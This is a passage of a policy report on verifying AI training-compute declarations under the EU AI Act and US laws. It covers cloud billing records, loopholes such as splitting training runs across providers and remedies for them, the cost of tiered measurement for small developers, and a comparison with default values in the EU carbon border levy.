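Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which already keep records for billing. If one customer rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for months, that is good evidence of a large training run. Erben and colleagues say that such records give an upper bound on the size of the run, and that a more precise figure requires several kinds of measurement.

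*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a procedure for US export controls that regulators could adapt. Under these controls, the government might limit how much compute a cloud company sells to certain customers. The company would calculate each customer's total from peak throughput, utilisation, time and the number of chips, then check it against the hours it billed. If it couldn't measure utilisation, it could use a default. It would report the totals twice a year. If the default were 100 percent, the report would amount to a Tier 1 declaration made by the cloud company instead of the developer.

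The main obstacles in the EU are legal. Erben and colleagues note that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the regulator would need help from other governments or the power to enforce EU law abroad. The records are also less independent when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for records as proof of compliance. A tiered scheme could go further and require these records from any developer that uses Tier 1 with rented chips. The developer would then have to obtain them itself, wherever the data centre was.

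### Whistleblowers and penalties

An employee may know that a token count is false even when all the documents are consistent. EU whistleblower protection law already applies to breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues propose letting staff at both developers and cloud companies report anonymously.

Baker and colleagues add that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, so a developer that misreports would have to keep many of them quiet or unaware of it. They propose that a verifier privately interview employees and ask them to check the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. An engineer who knows of no fraud might still notice that the stated training dates are wrong. The verifier could also offer financial rewards, but only for allegations it can confirm independently. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether this approach would work against a developer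 that divides up information carefully and hires loyal staff.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, have them recalled, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined at most €30 million. If the company expects a one in ten chance of getting caught, its expected fine is at most €3 million, which may be less than complying with the duties would cost. Recall is probably the stronger deterrent for a company that depends on a single model. More frequent random checks would also help by raising the chance of detection without a change to the law.

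### Dividing one project into several

A developer can divide the computing for a single model among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole run. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares this to "structuring" in finance, where criminals split a large payment into small ones to stay below a reporting limit. Spreading the run across one company's data centres would not hide it. Using several companies makes the total compute harder to discover but doesn't change the legal total, since every part still counts towards the model's cumulative compute.

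Splitting a run this way used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) warns that this defence depends on each company recognising training on its own chips. If a customer can disguise training as something else, the companies won't know which records to combine.

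The other way to divide a project is by stages or techniques. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes four remedies. It mainly covers the US executive order that Trump has since revoked, but it also covers the AI Act.

| Technique | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Count the fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute |
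| Learning from a teacher model | Cover the student whenever the teacher is above the threshold, or use a threshold ten times lower |
| Expanding a small trained model into a larger one | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or cautiously to 2 × 10^24 |
| Using far more compute to answer each question | Convert the extra into equivalent training compute and add it |

The 15 percent comes from a scaling law. Test error varies by about 1 percent by chance, so only an improvement of about 2 percent is detectable, which takes roughly 14.4 percent more compute. The rule would spare regulators the tens of thousands of lightly modified models online. But it would weaken the EU's current approach, because the Commission already counts fine-tuning of any size. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of original training and 1.2 × 10^24 of fine-tuning is over the EU's main threshold now, but would be under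 it if the fine-tuning didn't count. The useful part of Pistillo and Villalobos's rule is that it adds up fine-tuning done in instalments.

That idea could strengthen the EU's one-third rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. Three related companies could each add 30 percent to a model that began at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing it to 2 × 10^25. If each compared its work only with the version it received, none would pass the one-third threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the threshold is only indicative, and that the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore disregard the threshold. Casper and colleagues' definition, which treats companies in a formal partnership as one developer, would be a clearer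 solution.

The remedy for teacher models addresses a gap, since the Commission leaves a teacher's training out of the student's total even if the developer never releases the teacher. But a tenfold cut in the threshold seems excessive. Pistillo and Villalobos base it on the largest savings in the literature, while the language models in their own chart saved 60 percent, a factor of 2.5. Covering every student of a large teacher would also bring in some very small models. A more modest rule would require each declaration to name the teacher, released or not, and state its training compute, so the regulator could decide which students deserve attention.

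Expansion is less of a problem in the EU, because the Commission counts the compute used to train any weights a developer reuses. The fourth remedy concerns work done after training, so adopting it would make a training declaration measure something other than training.

### Choosing the tier afterwards

A developer can get a low figure without falsifying anything by making several honest estimates and filing the lowest. Suppose it samples utilisation in five separate weeks, and the results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 percent. The lowest of the five will on average be about 12 percent too low. The developer of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would then typically declare 9.7 × 10^24, which is just below the EU's main threshold and well within the Commission's 30 percent margin. The same can happen when a developer compares estimates from different tiers, or from the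 two Tier 2 methods.

The remedy is for developers to commit to a method in advance. The early notification that Erben and colleagues recommend would include the expected utilisation, the number format and the estimation method, so it could also serve as a baseline. If a developer later switched methods, the regulator would see how much the switch had changed the figure.

A developer should still be able to move to a higher tier, since the high default is meant to encourage measurement, but it should not be able to move back. If its counters record 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it shouldn't be able to discard the log and file a Tier 2 estimate of 9.7 × 10^24. The simplest rule is to require it to submit every estimate it has made.

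### Declaring too much

Tier 1 overstates compute by design. Two developers could each declare 6 × 10^25 FLOP with the full-utilisation default, although one ran its chips at 20 percent and used 1.2 × 10^25 while the other ran them at 60 percent and used 3.6 × 10^25. Both actually exceeded the 10^25 threshold. Actual compute can't exceed a correct Tier 1 figure, so the default may place a model above the threshold when its actual compute is below it, but not the reverse.

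It does make the figure a worse guide to capability. The research cited earlier estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a threefold difference in compute equals about 14 months of algorithmic progress. Regulators should publish the tier beside each figure so that people don't rank models by numbers that aren't comparable.

Some developers may prefer the vagueness of a Tier 1 figure, which reveals only chip-hours. A rival that knew both the chip-hours and the measured operations could calculate utilisation, which shows how good the developer's engineering is. A company that will be above the threshold anyway therefore has a reason to stay at Tier 1 even if it has excellent logs, and the regulator loses little by allowing it.

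Padding the hours is more serious. Once a model is over the threshold, declaring more hours for it adds no duties, and the extra hours can conceal other work. Suppose the developer with 16,384 chips used 4.6 million of its 35.4 million hours on a second model that it never declared. If it attributed all 35.4 million to the declared model, an auditor who looked only for missing hours would find none. For developers well above the threshold, the auditor should also ask for scheduler records showing that the declared run used all the hours attributed to it.

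## Judge the burden on smaller developers

A reporting scheme can burden a small developer in two ways. Measuring compute takes staff time and, at Tier 3, an auditor. A developer that doesn't measure has to use the default, which may push its model over a threshold and bring duties that its actual compute would not. It can usually avoid those extra duties only by measuring.

### What it costs to reach each threshold

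EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026. The amounts below show the rent a developer will have paid at that price when its compute reaches each threshold, both as calculated by the full-utilisation default and as actually used. They use the 16-bit peak and would halve at the 8-bit peak.

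| Training compute | Rent when the default reaches it | Rent when actual compute reaches it, at 50% utilisation | The same at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | $83,000 | $166,000 | $414,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | $830,000 | $1.7 million | $4.1 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | $8.3 million | $16.6 million | $41 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $83 million | $166 million | $414 million |

The default can wrongly place a developer above a threshold if its spending falls between the amounts in the second column and the column for its own utilisation. At 20 percent utilisation, the range for the EU's main threshold is $8.3 million to $41 million.

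Small customers probably pay more per hour than large ones. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals was $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. The cloud company Nebius raised its pay-as-you-go price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* on the Chinese news site TMTPost. Customers who reserve large clusters for several months can get discounts, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. At $4.50 an hour, the default reaches 10^23 FLOP after $126,000 in rental fees and 10^25 FLOP after $12.6 million.

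Only a very well-funded company can spend $83 million on chips for one model, so almost no small developer can reach the 10^26 thresholds in California and New York. A successful start-up or a national research project could afford to train a model that reaches the EU's main threshold, but few university groups could.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold, by contrast, corresponds to $83,000 of compute, which a research grant could cover. The *Deep Ignorance* run would have cost about $46,000 at the November price. One version of the largest Pythia model, which its developers built for research, has a Tier 1 figure of 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about four fifths of the threshold. Crossing this threshold has milder consequences, since developers of general-purpose models have documentation duties but do not need the evaluations and security measures required for models with systemic risk.

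If regulators made counter logs compulsory from 10^24 FLOP, as proposed earlier, the requirement would reach start-ups spending $830,000.

### Who the default treats worst

The full-utilisation default penalises inefficiency because it overstates training compute by a factor of 2 at 50 percent utilisation and 5 at 20 percent. Suppose two developers each train a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP on rented H100s. One runs at 50 percent utilisation, pays $5 million and declares 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The other runs at 20 percent, pays $12.4 million and declares 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU's main threshold. The second developer therefore faces the systemic-risk duties in addition to the higher training cost.

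Tiered methods with conservative defaults seem likely to hurt small teams most, since these teams have fewer specialists, often use older chips and may share a cluster. The published figures support only part of that argument.

The evidence on smaller developers' skill at achieving high utilisation is mixed. *Deep Ignorance* reports 56 percent utilisation on 128 chips, while the nine largest jobs in Nvidia's sample averaged under 14 percent. But small clusters have an advantage because their chips lose less time communicating with one another, and small teams that publish their utilisation are probably better at managing it than those that don't.

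Older chips don't raise the overstatement factor by themselves, because Tier 1 uses each chip's own peak. EngGPT2 trained on A100s and Beam on much newer GB300s, and both averaged about 21 percent utilisation in pre-training when running normally. Developers using older chips do reach a threshold after spending less money. EconoTimes gives a price of $10.85 an hour for a B300, the GPU in Beam's GB300s, which is 3.7 times the H100's price for about 2.3 times its 16-bit peak. Under the default, a developer therefore reaches 10^25 FLOP after spending $13.4 million on B300s or $8.3 million on H100s. But the developer with H100s also gets more training for its money if utilisation is the same, so it has little reason to object.

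The objection is strongest for shared clusters. Two teams that use the same chip for an hour may each have to declare the whole hour at full speed. A team that reserves chips but uses them only half the time has a similar problem. If its chips run at 40 percent of full speed while busy, utilisation over the reserved hours is 20 percent, and the overstatement factor doubles from 2.5 to 5.

### What it would cost to measure

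Supporters of a high default can reply that nobody has to use it. Whether that is a fair answer depends on the price of the alternatives. There seem to be no published prices for Tier 2 or Tier 3, so the estimates here rest on assumptions:

- An engineer costs $1,000 a day.
- A Tier 2 estimate takes five days, including a check by a second method, and costs $5,000.
- Tier 3 takes 30 days of engineering and a $50,000 audit, or $80,000 in total.

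Under the assignment rule proposed earlier, a developer needs Tier 2 only if its Tier 1 figure is above the threshold, and Tier 3 only if its Tier 2 estimate is too close to the threshold. At 40 percent utilisation, a developer would have to spend nearly twice as much on renting compute to need Tier 3 as to need Tier 2.

| Threshold | Cheapest run that needs Tier 2 | Tier 2 adds | Cheapest run that needs Tier 3, at 40% utilisation | Tier 3 adds |
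|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | $83,000 | 6% | $159,000 | 50% |
| 10^25 FLOP | $8.3 million | 0.06% | $15.9 million | 0.5% |
| 10^26 FLOP | $83 million | 0.006% | $159 million | 0.05% |

The reply is convincing at the two higher thresholds. Even if Tier 3 cost five times as much as assumed, it would add only 2.5 percent to the cost of the cheapest training run that needed it for the EU's main threshold. At 10^23 FLOP, Tier 2 is still affordable, but Tier 3 is disproportionately expensive. Regulators should accept a Tier 2 estimate as final there, especially because the threshold is only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose.

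Most of the Tier 3 cost is labour. A run on 512 chips for 30 days, with two counter readings per chip every 30 seconds, produces about 88 million readings, which would fit on a laptop. So it is reasonable to ask a start-up to save its logs even if it will probably never need an audit. The start-up may need help from its cloud provider or university to read the counters on machines it doesn't control.

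### Whether small developers keep the records

These estimates assume that the developer has the necessary records. Erben and colleagues are confident that "any major developer" carefully tracks its compute spending and efficiency because so much money is at stake, but they offer no survey to support this economic argument. They also acknowledge that developers seldom report training compute, and that much of the paper's guidance relies on limited data and informal discussions with AI company staff. Nearly all large developers probably keep spending records, but efficiency records may be less common, since only about a fifth of the workloads on Nvidia's own clusters reported utilisation.

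The economic argument gets weaker as the budget shrinks. Raising utilisation from 20 to 25 percent cuts the rent by a fifth. On an $8.3 million run that saves $1.7 million, which justifies hiring someone to monitor the chips. On an $83,000 run it saves $17,000, or about 17 days of an engineer's time. A small team may reasonably never measure its utilisation. The MedBERT developers didn't report their number format either.

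The parameter formula needs only a model's parameter and token counts, which a developer that has trained a language model from scratch almost certainly knows. The argument that records already exist therefore applies to most small developers, but only for Tier 2.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, adds that model providers will have to track compute anyway to work out their energy consumption. That is true of companies that already know the AI Act covers them, but it is less help to a university group still trying to find out whether it is covered.

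Companies that modify somebody else's model have a harder time. According to the submission, they may have no way to know the original model's training compute, because its developer only has to disclose it to the authorities. The submission also raises the concern that a small company could become responsible for a systemic-risk model by making a minor change to a model just below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's one-third rule removes most of that danger. But a modifier that has to use the Commission's fallback threshold for models without systemic risk would reach it after only $28,000 of H100 rent under the full-utilisation default. Small modifiers probably have more to gain than any other developers discussed here from properly estimating the compute they use.

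### High defaults in the EU's carbon border levy

The EU already uses deliberately high defaults in its carbon border levy, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 2026 the levy has charged importers for the greenhouse gases that foreign producers emit when making goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser. Importers can declare verified data from the producer or use the EU's default values.

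IISD's *Navigating the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2026), a think tank's guide for exporters, says the EU deliberately sets the defaults high. The EU then adds a mark-up of 10 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028. An importer that can't establish the country of origin has to use an even higher value. IISD expects exporters without verified data to be at a growing disadvantage.

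Suppose a steel mill emits 1.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and the default before the mark-up is 2 tonnes. The importer would declare 2.2 tonnes in 2026 and 2.6 tonnes in 2028, so the overstatement factor would rise from about 1.4 to 1.6. The full-utilisation default for compute has a much larger overstatement factor.

Like Tier 1, the levy's defaults take little account of how a particular producer works. For most countries, importers using the defaults must apply blast-furnace steel benchmarks even if the mill used another method, according to OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* (2025).

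The best evidence on small producers comes from Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, a report for Chinese firms by the climate think tank Sandbag. For flat steel, it finds that the defaults may cost less than actual data for a producer that exports under 550 tonnes a year in 2026, or under 350 tonnes in 2034. This is what one would expect if verification has a large fixed cost:

**break-even exports = fixed cost of verified data ÷ saving per tonne**

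If the fixed cost stays the same, a fall in the break-even point from 550 to 350 tonnes means the saving per tonne grows by 57 percent. A producer below the break-even point can measure its emissions but would lose money by doing so. These exporters are very small, since 550 tonnes is about 0.02 percent of the 2.5 million tonnes of flat steel that China sends to the EU under the levy.

Even producers who want to supply actual data may struggle to find a verifier. EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* describes a draft of the EU's rules that gives this as one reason for phasing in the mark-ups. The Commission wanted importers to rely on the defaults at first and switch to actual emissions later. In July 2026 Shanghai Metals Market's *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags* still described a verification bottleneck for Asian exporters of stainless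 steel. There are presumably very few qualified compute auditors, and they would tend to serve the largest clients first. A regulator introducing Tier 3 should therefore accept unaudited logs from small developers until enough auditors are available.

Many developing countries call the levy unfair. In the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), Alfonso Medinilla of the think tank ECDPM links much of the criticism to the EU's decision to impose its own carbon price on foreign goods. He also says that countries differ greatly in their ability to respond, depending on factors such as affordable capital and the quality of their institutions. Only the second point applies to compute, since the right to measure is less useful to a developer that lacks the money or staff to do it.

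The levy's exemption for small amounts doesn't always help small producers. *CBAM Documentation for African Exporters* (2026), a checklist by the editors of AfricaBusiness.com, explains that the limit of 50 tonnes a year applies to the importer. A tiny foundry that sells to a large importer may therefore still have to supply emissions data. A small company that sells synthetic data could face the same problem, because even if the law exempts it, a large customer will need to know how much compute went into the data. More manufacturers may soon face such requests. *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (Silva, 2026) reports that a provisional deal in December 2026 would extend the levy to 417 more products from 2028.

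The levy's default costs the importer money on every tonne, but a compute default has no effect unless it puts a model over a threshold. A developer that used 10^24 FLOP and declares 5 × 10^24 under the default has no extra obligations under the EU's main threshold. The compute default is therefore easier on the smallest developers than on those just below a threshold.

### The case that thresholds already spare small developers

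Casper et al. and Erben et al. both see compute thresholds as advantageous because they mostly spare smaller developers. These developers may therefore need no further relief.

This view is right about a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which developers spending less than $83 million on H100s stay below even if they use the default. It is mostly right about 10^25 but does not hold for 10^23. It also assumes that the declared figure is close to the actual one. A developer that overstates its compute fivefold would reach a 10^25 threshold after using only 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

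Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from an AI developer, is more sceptical of thresholds in general. It argues that they can bring disproportionate scrutiny to models that are no riskier than those below the threshold, and notes that many small models outperform larger ones. A high default makes this worse by also drawing in models that are below the threshold. It also takes up the regulator's time. Erben and colleagues warn that officials could run short of capacity if hundreds of models pass 10^25 FLOP, and unnecessary cases would add to their workload.

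### Forms of relief

Usage statements from cloud providers would be the simplest way to help developers who rent chips. A statement of chip types and hours, drawn from billing records, would leave them almost no work to do for Tier 1, but it wouldn't reduce the overstatement unless it also included utilisation. Customers may not want their provider to record that much about their work. The statements also wouldn't help universities that own their clusters.

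**Free sample tests** deal with the overstatement directly. The regulator would send an engineer, or supply software, to measure utilisation on a few randomly chosen days. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's main threshold in the coming months. Testing 50 models at $5,000 each would cost $250,000. The number of models is very uncertain, though. Projections by Erben and colleagues for August 2025 to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, and testing the higher number would cost about $10 million. The public would be paying for a private company's paperwork, and a sample can still miss changes later in the run.

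A cheaper option is to publish good instructions. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators or standards bodies provide estimation methods, acceptable error margins and documentation templates. A form that applied the parameter formula and its main corrections could cut the time for a Tier 2 estimate from five days to about one. Publishing instructions has few drawbacks and should probably come first.

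**A lower default for small declarants** would take no extra work to administer, but the declared figure would no longer be an upper bound. As with a lower default for everyone, it would most help efficient developers, who need the least help. Those developers might not be very small, either. With a 40 percent default, a developer could spend about $21 million on H100s before its declaration reached the EU's main threshold, and it might still qualify as small if the rule defined size by revenue or staff.

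Sandbag's *CBAM Call for Evidence* (2025) suggests closing loopholes in the carbon border levy by using default values for everyone and ending the use of actual data. That would also spare small producers the cost of verification. It would be a bad rule for compute, because developers could not correct an overstated figure and would have no reason to measure.

**An exemption by revenue** relieves smaller developers the most. New York's RAISE Act reportedly applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and California's SB 53 reportedly uses the same figure for its strictest duties. Anyone relying on these cut-offs should check the statutes, including whether they count the revenue of affiliated companies. A revenue test is easy to apply because companies already keep audited accounts, and it makes the compute default almost irrelevant to a small firm. The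 EU's main threshold applies regardless of revenue.

A revenue test can exempt a company that trains a very large model with investors' money before it sells anything. Beam took about 10.3 million chip-hours for pre-training and reinforcement learning, which would cost around $112 million at the November price for B300s. Its Tier 1 figure for those two stages is 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a project about 20 percent larger would pass 10^26 under the default. A start-up with that much capital can afford to measure its compute, and its model could be as capable as one from a company with billions in sales. A state that wants to exempt small companies could also make the exemption depend on training spending, in line with the separate cost threshold that Casper and colleagues recommend. A company with little revenue would then lose the exemption once a single model cost more than, say, $50 million.
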